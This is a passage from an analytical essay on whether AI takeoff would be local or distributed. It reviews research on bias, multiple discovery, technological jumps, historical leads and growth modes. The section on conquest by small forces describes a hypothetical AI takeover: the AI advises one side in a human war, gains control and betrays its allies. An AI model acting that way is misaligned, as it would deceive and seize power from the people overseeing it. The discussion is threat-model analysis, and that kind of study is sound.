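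The difference matters greatly for a forecast. If the true chance of a local takeoff were 10 percent, a person who prefers to be cautious would still say 10 percent, while a person whose mind multiplied the odds by 20 would say 69 percent. Only the second person has the bias that Vinding suspects, and we can't tell from reports of how foragers treat upstarts whether foragers overestimate the odds or are only being cautious.

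Some research suggests that people are more tolerant of false alarms when missing a real threat would be dangerous. *Sharing conspiracy theories and staying in power* reports that leaders who saw conspiracies where there were none seemed more dominant during a conflict between groups, and made a less favourable impression when there was no conflict. But people can value a leader who is quick to suspect conspiracies without sharing those suspicions.

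The threshold also matters for Hanson's argument that most work on AI risk could wait if a sudden takeover by one project is unlikely. Whether it can wait depends on how unlikely the takeover is, how bad it would be, and how much early work would cost and achieve. Someone who gives a takeover a 5 percent chance and wants a large effort to prevent it may not be making an error.

### Would the alertness extend to machines, firms and distant events?

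The foragers Boehm described were responding to people they knew, and the warning signs were personal behavior such as boasting, stinginess and giving orders. A forecaster cannot observe such signs in an AI that does not yet exist. The heads of AI companies may show many of them, but a chief executive's arrogance is not evidence that the company's software will improve faster than its rivals'.

Small-group instincts may nevertheless affect how people think about large, impersonal systems. In *Folk-economic beliefs*, Boyer and Petersen (2017) argue that news about the modern economy activates mental systems that evolved for exchange and alliance among foragers. When two people divide a carcass, whatever one takes the other loses. Many people think about international trade the same way and conclude that if foreigners gain, their own country must lose, though economists argue that both sides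 can gain. Boyer and Petersen point out that ignorance alone should produce vague or random opinions, whereas popular errors about economics tend to follow particular patterns.

If they are right, Vinding's suggestion is at least plausible. Someone who thinks of AI progress as a fixed resource to be divided, like a carcass, would expect one laboratory's gain to be everyone else's loss, and might overlook the possibility that improvements spread and every laboratory speeds up. That would make a local takeoff seem more likely than it is.

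But another belief on Boyer and Petersen's list would have the opposite effect. Many people assume that rent and price controls will do what the government intended. Someone with the same faith in AI regulation would expect the authorities to restrain a project that was becoming too powerful. A critic can easily choose whichever instinct explains a forecast they already disagree with. Even for trade and immigration, several combinations of instincts could account for the same belief.

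Boyer and Petersen were also writing about people with no training in economics. Economists often reject these beliefs, which suggests that study can override the intuitions behind them. Many AI forecasters have spent years thinking about takeoff, so an instinct of this kind would probably affect them less than the public. They might still rely on it for questions their models leave out, such as whether governments would unite against a leading project.

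A machine does not have to look human to seem like an agent. The babies in Meng and colleagues' experiments watched animated characters, and other studies suggest that babies treat even moving geometric shapes as having goals. Adults may just as easily see an upstart in an AI if someone describes it as wanting resources and hiding its plans. There is no obvious upstart if someone describes the same software as a service that thousands of firms rent. Any instinct would then favour the local scenario partly because of how people describe it.

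Distance in time is a harder obstacle. Foragers who misjudged a bully in their own camp could suffer for it within days. They gained or lost nothing by predicting who would hold power thirty years later, so evolution could not make such predictions accurate or bias them in a useful direction. If an instinct about upstarts affects long-range forecasts, it does so as a side effect, much as a film about a shark can frighten someone at home. The viewer's fear does not usually lead to a belief that a shark is nearby, and the instinct might likewise make people afraid of a future concentration of power without changing how likely they think it is.

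## Do people give single inventors and leaders too much credit?

Vinding also suspects a cultural bias. If Westerners habitually credit events to outstanding individuals, they may too readily believe that one inventor or laboratory will build superintelligence alone. Psychologists have tested whether people favour explanations that centre on individuals. But individuals might deserve the credit, so we need evidence from historians and economists to tell whether these explanations are wrong.

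### Who people see behind events

Morris and Peng (1994), in *Culture and Cause*, compared how American and Chinese people explain the same events. In the first study, students watched animations of social events, such as a fish moving near a group of other fish, and of physical events, such as one object striking another. The Americans were more likely to think the single fish moved for reasons of its own, but the two groups explained the physical events in much the same way. The researchers also looked at newspaper reports of the same murders. English-language newspapers wrote more about the killer's character, and Chinese-language newspapers wrote more about his circumstances. In a survey about recent murders, Chinese respondents were also more likely to think that different circumstances could have prevented the killings.

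Psychologists call the habit of explaining behaviour by character and overlooking circumstances the *fundamental attribution error*. *Cultural Variations in Cognition*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, makes too strong a claim when it says, citing Morris and Peng, that the error "fails to occur" in China. In 1998 Incheol Choi and Richard Nisbett found that Koreans, like Americans, took an essay to reflect its writer's opinions even when they knew that someone else had chosen which side the writer would argue. When participants first had to write such an essay themselves, Koreans made the error much less, while Americans kept making it.

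People who resist crediting individuals may still credit organisations. Tanya Menon, Michael Morris and colleagues (1999) compared American and Japanese newspaper reports about rogue traders who had lost their employers enormous sums. American reporters wrote more about the trader, and Japanese reporters more about the firm. Someone who tends to focus on organisations might doubt that a lone genius will build superintelligence but readily believe that a single company will. The cultural difference that Vinding relies on could therefore have more effect on whether people imagine the winner as a person or a company than on whether they imagine a single winner at all.

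### Credit for leaders

Meindl, Ehrlich and Dukerich (1985), in *The Romance of Leadership*, proposed that people exaggerate how much leaders affect a company's results, especially when the results are extremely good or bad. They drew on press coverage, academic journals and three experiments, and cited earlier research suggesting that belief in leaders' power had "vastly outstripped reality". If they are right, people would be especially prone to give leaders too much credit for an AI takeoff, because its results would be extreme.

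Two years later, Meindl and Ehrlich tested whether attributing a company's results to its leaders also makes those results look better. They gave 111 business students a fact sheet about a company, with a paragraph that attributed its performance to its leaders, its employees, the market or government regulation. Students who read that the leaders were responsible rated the company as more profitable and less risky.

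That finding has not held up. Hammond, Schyns and colleagues, in a replication also called *The Romance of Leadership*, repeated the experiment with 292 business students and 448 working adults and found no consistent advantage for leadership. When they pooled the two samples, they found one difference, in how favourably people rated the company's performance. Companies that owed their success to leaders scored 7.38, compared with 7.31 for employees and 6.88 for regulation. People may trust success more when it comes from inside the company, which would be sensible. Two further studies, which added female leaders and failing companies, did not support the original result either.

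People could still overestimate what leaders achieve, since the experiment measured only whether leadership makes a company look better. Hammond and colleagues also describe research on people who are especially inclined to romanticise leaders. These people favoured projects whose leader seemed likely to succeed, even after the experimenters told them that the outcome did not depend on the leader. Of all this research, this finding comes closest to showing that faith in an individual distorts a forecast, but the experimenters did not ask participants whether one project would outgrow all the others.

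### The assumption that every pattern has a leader

Mitchel Resnick, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that people look for someone in charge even when nobody is. In *Beyond the Centralized Mindset* (Resnick, 1996), he describes working with about a dozen high-school students on StarLogo, a program for simulating thousands of simple creatures at once. Two students built a one-lane road on which each car slowed down if another was close ahead and otherwise sped up to the limit. Students who saw the model expected the cars to spread out evenly, and were surprised when a traffic jam formed without an accident or obstacle to cause it.

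Another pair wanted to simulate ants that gather their dead into piles. One suggested that a leader ant could tell the others where to go. They resisted the idea that piles could form without a chosen site, although another student had programmed termites to gather wood chips without one. Her termites picked up any chip they bumped into and dropped it when they bumped into another chip. Because a pile that vanished could never restart, about 2,000 scattered chips gradually became 34 piles.

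Resnick concluded that people explain patterns "by lead or by seed", assuming that either a leader or an irregularity present from the start caused them. Scientists can do this too. In 1970 Evelyn Fox Keller and Lee Segel showed how slime-mould cells could cluster without special cells signalling them to gather, yet other researchers kept assuming for the next decade that such cells existed.

Resnick studied only a dozen volunteers, whom he coached himself, so his work can't show how common this mindset is. Grotzer, Solis and Derbiszewska (2014), in *Leveraging Fourth and Sixth Graders' Experiences to Reveal Understanding*, interviewed eight younger children about situations they knew well. The children understood leaderless processes better than the researchers had expected. Most of Resnick's students also came to appreciate such processes as they built more models. The mindset therefore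 seems to weaken with familiarity, so AI researchers, who see ideas pass between laboratories every week, may have less of it than the public.

### Invention as the work of a collective brain

Henrich objects to the idea of the heroic inventor because he sees a society as a *collective brain*, whose inventiveness depends mostly on how many people it contains and how well they learn from one another. Lucky finds and new combinations of old ideas are more common when more people are in contact.

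He illustrates the theory in his book *The Secret of Our Success* with two imaginary peoples. Each Genius has a 1 in 10 chance of working out a certain invention alone during a lifetime, but has only one friend to learn from. Each Butterfly has a 1 in 1,000 chance but ten friends. Anyone who lacks the invention has a 50 percent chance of learning it from each friend who has it. If *p* is the share of people who end up with the invention, then

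Geniuses: *p* = 1 − 0.9 × (1 − *p*/2), which gives about 18 percent.

Butterflies: *p* = 1 − 0.999 × (1 − *p*/2)^10, which gives about 99.9 percent.

The Butterflies are a hundred times worse at inventing, yet nearly all of them get the invention. The example explains why a well-connected society has better technology, but is less useful for predicting who will invent something first. If the two peoples were equally large, the first Genius would probably make the invention long before the first Butterfly did.

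### What multiple discoveries show

If inventors depend mostly on shared knowledge, several of them should often arrive at the same idea independently. Historians have found many examples of this *multiple discovery*. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both worked out natural selection. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office only hours before Elisha Gray, a rival telephone developer, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025). *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 cases and concludes that inventions become inevitable once the conditions for them are in place.

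*Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes the sociologist Robert Merton's 1961 hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that seem to have only one discoverer. Other researchers may have been close to the same discovery and stopped when they heard it had been made. That surely happens, but the hypothesis is hard to refute because its defenders can explain any apparent exception this way.

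Merton was more careful about what "inevitable" means. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963), he pointed out that historians know who made a discovery but seldom how many others tried and failed. If only a few people work on a hard problem, they may not solve it for a long time. He warned that governments could cause such delays by cutting "wasteful" duplicate research.

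Merton also suggested that scientists themselves feed the heroic-inventor myth, for reasons that have little to do with Western psychology. They want credit for being first but feel they ought to be modest, so they play down how often others reach the same result. He noticed that biographies claiming their subject cared nothing about priority often described him fighting over it a few pages later. The law may also favour the myth in technology. According to INSEAD Knowledge, scientists can share credit when several teams make the same discovery, but institutions are less flexible about inventions.

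### How much did the famous inventors contribute?

Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argued that even the most celebrated inventions usually had several inventors. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley, 2011), he cites a historian who names eight people who developed steamboats, including Robert Fulton. Lemley thinks Fulton became famous mainly because he obtained a broad patent, decades after some of the others. Similarly, James Watt improved the steam engine rather than inventing it. Lemley offers ordinary reasons why several people come up with the same invention. If batteries suddenly become cheap and long-lasting, for example, many people will think of making the same devices portable.

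In *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), John Howells and Ron Katznelson argue that Lemley got the history wrong. They say Thomas Edison's light bulb lasted a hundred times longer than the earlier lamp Lemley credits to William Sawyer and Albon Man, which burned for only a few hours, and that this longer life made electric lighting economical after thirty years of experiments. They also deny that Glenn Curtiss raced the Wright brothers to powered flight. The Wrights applied for their patent in March 1903, and Curtiss, an engine maker, did not try to sell them an engine until May 1906.

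In *Lemley Responds*, Lemley (2011) answered that his critics had examined only four of the 33 inventions he discussed and agreed with him about two of those. He added that Edison and the Wrights had made "important but incremental" contributions. He and his critics could both be right, because an inventor can build on other people's work and still produce the one version that succeeds. Someone who knows only that Edison improved an existing lamp can't tell whether he was a week or ten years ahead of his rivals. The AI equivalent would be a laboratory that starts from published methods and adds one improvement that makes everything else work.

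### How often discoveries really have a second discoverer

Lists of multiple discoveries have a more basic weakness, which is that nobody compiled a matching list of discoveries made only once. The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that could supply the missing total:

| What researchers counted | How often others got there too |
|---|---|
| Research projects, from a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics | About 2.5% |
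| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| US patents, from disputes over who invented first, 1998–2014 | 0.02% |

The patent figure is probably much too low, because inventors who learn that their idea is already patented have little reason to apply. But even the higher figures suggest that most discoveries could easily have been missed for years. Clancy calculates that if an unpublished idea has a 2 to 3 percent chance each year of occurring to someone else, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody will publish it within twenty years.

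Important ideas attract more people. Scientific papers on proteins whose structures several teams had found independently gathered 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for proteins that only one team had studied. Clancy gives the example of an idea with a 10 percent chance of being discovered each year, which would have only a 12 percent chance of remaining undiscovered for twenty years. He therefore thinks the central parts of human knowledge would look much the same without any particular discoverer, but many peripheral parts would differ. The discoveries that depend most on one person are those whose importance nobody can see in advance, because few people are looking for them.

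Isolated from each other during the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians developed different specialities. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis said in 1990 that he had asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for twenty years, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a great deal of work on such problems. Both countries had plenty of talent, so talented people working separately do not necessarily make the same discoveries.

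### Teams are replacing individuals

Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi analysed about 20 million papers and 2 million patents in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007). Between 1955 and 2000, the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5. By 2000, a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a single author's to receive at least 1,000 citations.

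Some of the growth may reflect more generous rules about who counts as an author, and teams may attract citations partly because they have more money and colleagues. Even so, major advances have become less likely to come from a lone researcher. But a team usually works for one employer or a few, so this trend is not evidence against a single laboratory dominating the field. If the best research needs larger and larger teams, the trend may even favour the organisations that can afford them.

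### What happens when a star or a leader dies

None of this shows that individuals are interchangeable. Researchers have studied unexpected deaths to measure what one person contributes. Star scientists tend to work with talented colleagues, who might have done well without them, but a sudden death removes the star and leaves the colleagues in place.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly or young. They compared the stars' co-authors with similar researchers whose eminent collaborators were still alive. After a star died, co-authors' output, adjusted for journal quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. Co-authors who had worked on similar subjects lost the most, which suggests that they missed the star's ideas, not only the star's influence with journals and funders. If a star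 had 40 co-authors, their combined loss would equal the output of two or three of them, in addition to the loss of the star's own work.

In a follow-up study of 452 stars, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found that former collaborators published much less in a star's specialities after the star died. But outsiders published about 8 percent more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. So a leading scientist can help collaborators while discouraging outsiders from entering the field. Someone who looked only at the collaborators would overestimate how much the whole field depended on the star.

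*Do Leaders Matter?*, by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005), provides the best evidence that political leaders matter. Jones and Olken identified 57 national leaders since the Second World War who had died in office from illness or accidents. Economic growth changed more around these deaths than at other times, which would not be expected if leaders made no difference. The effect appeared mainly in countries where the leader had been an autocrat. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, which over ten years would make an economy about 16 percent larger than it otherwise would have been.

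An extra 1.5 points of growth is a large effect for one person to have, and it rules out the view that leaders are only figureheads. But it is far smaller than a local takeoff requires, since it would not let one country outgrow the rest of the world within an ordinary lifetime. The contrast between autocracies and democracies is more relevant to AI, because individuals seem to matter most where nobody can overrule them. The head of a laboratory could therefore have a great deal of influence over how it uses powerful AI, even if thousands of other people made the discoveries.

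### What distributed invention implies for AI

The historical evidence counts heavily against a takeoff started by one brilliant programmer working alone. Anyone who expects such a takeoff should consider it less likely, whether or not they accept Henrich's psychological claims. But most people who now expect one project to win have in mind a large company or a government programme, which already includes many inventors.

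Automated research would further weaken the historical argument, because a laboratory running a million copies of an AI that immediately share every result would have its own collective brain. But copies of one model may share the same blind spots, so a million of them would probably have fewer different ideas than a million people. If the laboratory kept its discoveries secret, it might also lose the help of outsiders who would otherwise have built on them.

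Merton described a scientific genius as the equivalent of many lesser scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them. Edge's *Kaleidoscopic Discovery Engine* quotes him calling the genius "merely an efficient source of insight". An AI that did the work of ten thousand researchers would be a genius in this sense. Others could probably make the same discoveries, but the AI might make them years earlier.

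How much protection this gives the rest of the world depends on how long takeoff lasts. Suppose the leading project relies on one crucial idea and keeps it secret. The table shows the chance that someone else discovers the idea before takeoff ends, assuming the chance of discovery is the same each year.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Takeoff lasts a month | A year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
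| 2.5% (typical research) | 0.2% | 2.5% | 22% |
| 10% (Clancy's example for an important idea) | 0.9% | 10% | 65% |
| 50% (many rivals looking for it) | 6% | 50% | 99.9% |

Rivals would almost certainly find an idea that many of them were looking for within ten years, but probably not within a month. So Vinding's point about innovation is a good argument against a slow local takeoff but a much weaker argument against a fast one. Rivals' chances would be higher if their own AI sped up their research, and a leak or theft could give them the idea at once.

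It also matters whether the idea looks valuable in advance. Every AI company knows that a cheaper way to train models would be very valuable, so several of them are likely to be looking for it at the same time. A project is more likely to get a lasting lead from an idea that its rivals have already dismissed.

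## Sudden jumps and lasting leads in the history of technology

A local takeoff would be less surprising if past inventions had often brought a century of progress in one step and given their owners a lasting lead. Large jumps have happened, though not often, and lasting leads are harder to find, at least in technologies that powerful rivals badly wanted.

### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 technological trends, including the heights of buildings, the sizes of ships and the power of explosives. It looked for *discontinuities*, sudden advances measured by how many years early they arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, it adds 200 units, which would have taken 100 years at the old pace. It took five, so the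 advance came 95 years early.

Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when they are very cold, are a real example of a sudden jump. Physicists discovered the first one in 1911, and for decades the highest temperature at which any of them worked rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year. Theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 a new ceramic worked at around 30 kelvin, and the next year a related compound worked at over 90. At the old pace, that gain of 60 kelvin would have taken 146 years, so it came about 145 years early (AI Impacts estimates 140). The record then rose by about 5.7 kelvin a year, and at that pace the same gain would have taken less than 11 years.

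The size of a jump depends heavily on the trend that researchers compare it with. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If we expect ships to grow by a constant percentage each year, it came about 400 years early. But the largest British warships had been growing by an increasing percentage, along a curve that would have reached infinite size around the late 1860s. Compared with that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

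AI Impacts found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of the 38 trends, and at least one of a hundred years or more in 15. It counted 88 jumps, from 63 events. Many appeared in records too patchy for anyone to say what to expect next, so in *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) also judged which jumps were "robust", meaning that they clearly broke with the earlier trend. Only ten events produced a robust jump of at least a hundred years, and they affected 12 of the 38 trends (32 percent). Grace expected the data to contain many small errors but would have been surprised if corrections added or removed more than three such events.

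### How often should we expect one?

The 32 percent figure is too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that they or others suspected of containing a jump. AI Impacts therefore treats the figure as a loose upper bound. The bound is loose partly because the researchers followed some trends for only a short time and may have missed jumps outside that period.

Even among these suspected jumps, several famous inventions were less sudden than their reputations suggest. Penicillin caused no jump in the decline of American syphilis deaths, which were already falling quickly. Eli Whitney's cotton gin was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of its time, but the records are poor, and earlier, lesser-known gins may have been bigger advances.

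Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to get a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors probably didn't choose entries with discontinuities in mind. He judged that 19 of the technologies had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities big (24 percent of the list). He guessed that a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large and robust discontinuity, which is 4 of the 50 technologies, or 8 percent. He rounded this to about 10 percent.

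Sempere's guess of a third is roughly consistent with the few cases that both studies covered. AI Impacts had investigated seven of the 12 technologies that he thought had probably had a big jump, and it had found a big jump in three of those seven. If the same share held for all 12, about five of the 50 technologies would qualify, or 10 percent. But Sempere relied mostly on quick reading and his own judgment, and he suspected that his interest in discontinuities made him see too many. He raised his estimate to 30 percent for AI, though he admitted he had no principled way to do so.

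These percentages cover a technology's whole history, and the chance of a jump in any given year is much lower. On average, each of AI Impacts' trends had a large, robust jump about once in a thousand years, but those jumps accounted for about 14 percent of all the progress in the average trend. If AI speeds up research so much that a laboratory makes a century of ordinary progress in a year, that year contains a century's worth of opportunities for a jump, and a yearly rate taken from slower times would make a jump seem far too unlikely.

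AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers several reasons to expect a jump in AI in particular, such as the possibility that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm. It finds none strong enough to put the chance above the low rate for technology in general, though it calls the question open. It also points out that an intelligence explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. A takeoff could therefore be over in months without any jump of the kind AI Impacts counted.

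They objected to the idea of an intelligence explosion on the grounds that feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough, for long enough, to dominate the world. They said they would find the idea more convincing if quantitative models implied very fast growth. Forethought's software model is an attempt to supply one, but its result depends on how much computing power the experiments need.

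### Why progress sometimes jumps

Some jumps happen when a gradually improving technology passes a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster year by year after 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic non-stop until its range reached about 1,600 miles. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. If the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had been able to make the crossing in 1903, its speed would have put it only about six years ahead of the ships.

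AI could improve in the same way. A system that can do 95 percent of a researcher's job still has to wait for a person to do the rest, so further improvements may have little effect on the pace of research until it can do the whole job. People who track only the pace of research would then see a sudden jump. Grace observes that someone watching the right trend could have predicted the jump that came with long-range missiles, because rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds.

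Jumps were also much more common in product features, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. An engineer can make one feature extreme by sacrificing others. A sudden gain on one measure of AI is therefore weak evidence of a sudden gain in its overall usefulness.

A jump can also be the start of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace made this comparison quickly and said it needed checking. If the pattern holds up, people who see a sudden advance in AI should expect faster progress to follow, as happened with superconductors.

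### How soon did others catch up?

These jumps are evidence about speed, but they don't show where the gains will end up, because a single winner also needs a lead that lasts. The table gives AI Impacts' estimates for six of the ten large and robust events, along with who produced each advance and when somebody matched or beat it.

| Event | How early | Who produced it | When somebody matched or beat it |
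|---|---|---|---|
| *Great Eastern* steamship | About 400 years | Brunel | About 40 years later |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | 2,085 years | Companies led by the American businessman Cyrus Field | 8 years later, when Field replaced the failed cable |
| Paris Gun, 1918 (height reached by a projectile) | 227 years | Germany | 24 years later, with Germany's V-2 rocket |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 7,000 years | United States | 4 years later, by the Soviet Union |
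| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | About 500 years | Soviet Union | About 15 months later, by the United States |
| 90-kelvin superconductor, 1987 | 140 years | University physicists | About a year later, with related compounds |

The size of a jump is a poor guide to how long the lead will last. Brunel's ship kept its record for decades because hardly anyone wanted another ship that never filled its holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit any target smaller than a city. Egypt had the longest lead of all, since its tallest pyramid was the tallest structure in the world for nearly four thousand years, but that height gave the Egyptians no way to take over their neighbours.

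By contrast, when a rival superpower badly wanted a weapon, it caught up within four years. Competition for advanced AI is much more like that rivalry than like the market for giant ships. But six cases can't establish a rule, and a four-year lead would be more than enough if takeoff lasted only a few months.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first nuclear weapons, is the best-known example of a project that suddenly acquired something no rival had. It cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Earlier explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

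But AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, although its evidence on cost was weak. The United States could destroy a city with one aeroplane, but at first it had only a few bombs. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949, with help from spies inside the American project.

Participants in Grace's reading group disagreed about whether the United States could have used its nuclear monopoly to control the world. One thought it might have succeeded by attacking Soviet cities at once and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few more cities might only have provoked it to overrun the rest of Europe.

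Grace thought American domination was plausible but pointed out that a small group within the project would have struggled to do the same. The United States already had the world's largest economy. The bomb is therefore a better precedent for a powerful state extending its lead than for a small project overtaking every state.

### Britain and the spread of industry

Britain industrialised first and tried to keep its methods to itself. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843, but the knowledge still spread. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, sailed for America in 1789 and helped set up mills there from memory. By 1914 both the United States and Germany had overtaken Britain in manufacturing.

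In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson contrasted farming and industry with the origin of life, in which one form seems to have eliminated every trace of its competitors. The gap between winners and losers was much smaller after the transitions to farming and industry. Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily, and thought it a good sign for the future.

Whether industrialisation had a single winner depends on what we count as a competitor. No inventor or factory owner took over the world, and neither did Britain alone, but European countries together used their industrial advantage to rule much of Asia and Africa. One of Hanson's readers suggested that the future of AI depends on whether companies will compete as inventors, countries or continents did. Some companies will get rich without dominating anyone if they resemble inventors, while a few leaders may dominate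 together if they resemble countries. A local takeoff would require one company to pull away from the others as Europe did from the other continents.

Hanson also described a team that had the right idea decades early but didn't gain a large lead over others. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated a computer mouse, video conferencing and linked documents to about a thousand computer professionals. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson saw this as support for his view that progress takes thousands of small improvements, not just a few insights.

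Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had contributed too little to their own improvement. A better mouse makes a programmer slightly more productive, but the programmer still has to write the next program. Engelbart's failure is therefore good evidence against expecting much from a small team with better tools, but weaker evidence about AI that can do the research itself.

### Conquest by a small force

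Hanson's account of a local takeoff requires one project to become more powerful than everyone else combined. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, argued that conquerors have managed with much less:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he captured Tenochtitlán, the capital of an empire of several million people.
- Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took its emperor hostage and ruled through him. The Spanish completed their conquest in 1572.
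- Afonso de Albuquerque usually commanded about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. Between 1506 and 1513 he carried out a plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes against enemies with more cannon than he had.

Kokotajlo had not heard of Afonso when he began writing. He expected to find a third conqueror from the same region and period, looked for one, and found Afonso. He thinks better technology explains only part of the conquerors' success, since 500 local warriors with Cortés's weapons would probably not have conquered Mexico. In his view, the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy, largely because they or their countrymen had done similar things before. An AI might likewise need to be only somewhat better than its opponents.

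Critics objected that disease explained much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might apply only in times of chaos, then withdrew the concession after reading three histories. He can point to Afonso, who benefited from neither plague nor civil war. But Afonso attempted less than the other conquerors, taking ports rather than whole empires, and he had reinforcements from home and better ships.

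Cortés's reliance on local allies is a stronger objection to the idea that a tiny force can defeat an empire. At the final assault on Tenochtitlán, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors, so the Spanish made up about 1 percent of his army. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could find allies too. It might advise one side in a human war and end up in charge of the winners, much as the Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies and ruled them.

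This is a plausible route to power, and it complicates Boehm's picture of a group uniting against an upstart. Cortés's allies united against the Aztec empire, the dominant power they resented, rather than against him, so people alert to domination can still join the wrong side. A forecaster who trusts the world to unite against a dangerous AI project should consider whether some governments would fear one another more than they feared the project.

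Kokotajlo also says that the conquerors had few failures compared with their successes, but some of the failures were severe. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the Spanish force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men inland through Florida in 1528, and only four of them survived. Famous victories are easier to remember than failed expeditions, so they are a poor guide to how often a small force wins, but they do show that one can win without god-like technology. None of these conquests gave anyone control of the world. Spain and Portugal remained rivals, and other European powers soon began competing with them.

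### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. Output seems to have grown at a fairly steady percentage rate for long periods, then switched to a much faster one. His preferred version of the model has three such periods, or *growth modes*. For comparison, he included the maximum size of animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years.

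| Mode | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 150 times (compared with brains) |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years, once fully established | About 145 times |

If another growth mode arrives with a similar speed-up, the economy will double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson thought this could happen within a century. *Economics Of The Singularity*, his 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, argues that machine intelligence is the most likely cause, because most income in rich countries pays for human labour and only something that replaces or greatly improves labour could speed up the whole economy so much.

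Hanson estimated the date of the next transition by counting how many times output doubled in each era. It doubled about nine times during the hunting era, seven times during the farming era, and, by 2008, about ten times under industry. By that count, the next transition was already overdue. If industry lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of brains did, the transition should come around 2075.

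The forecast of a doubling every week or two is less precise than it looks, because it rests on three earlier speed-ups and one choice of model. When Hanson simply added the growth curves together, the next doubling time ranged from about two and a half weeks to four years. His figures for the hunting era are also very uncertain, because those for the time before 10,000 BC came from only two population estimates. Hanson wrote in the paper's abstract that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode.

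His preferred model has also fit later data poorly. In it, the industrial mode overtakes the older one in 2020, which implies that the world economy should then have been growing by about 5.5 percent a year and accelerating. Actual growth has been closer to 3 percent.

Economic history may not divide into separate growth modes. The estimates in AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* suggest that growth rates have risen roughly in line with the size of the economy, so growth has sped up continuously. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* reports that a crude analysis puts the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on that trend, but it reaches no firm conclusion. Hanson had tested a smooth curve of this kind, which predicted infinite output in 2004 and fitted the data much worse than separate modes did, with an average error of 10 percent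 compared with 1.7 percent.

Yudkowsky objected to the choice of comparisons. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he described a critic who had classed the intelligence explosion with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which the critic said had never come true. Hanson classed it with brains, humans, farming and industry, and got a very different forecast. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis". Each side can keep answering with a new set of precedents, and there is no way to tell from the precedents which set is right.

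Hanson's pattern describes the growth of the whole economy, and he expects the gains to spread. But each new mode of growth began in a small part of the world. If a group with 1 percent of world output adopted a new mode and nobody copied it, the group would need between six and seven doublings to produce half of world output. That would have taken about 6,000 years with farming and about a century with industry, at its recent doubling time of 15 years. Other people therefore had plenty of time to learn the new methods. With a doubling time of two weeks, it would take three months. Hanson's forecast of very fast growth therefore weakens one of his reasons for doubting a single winner, unless AI methods spread between companies in weeks rather than decades.

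## What AI development up to late 2026 shows about speed and locus

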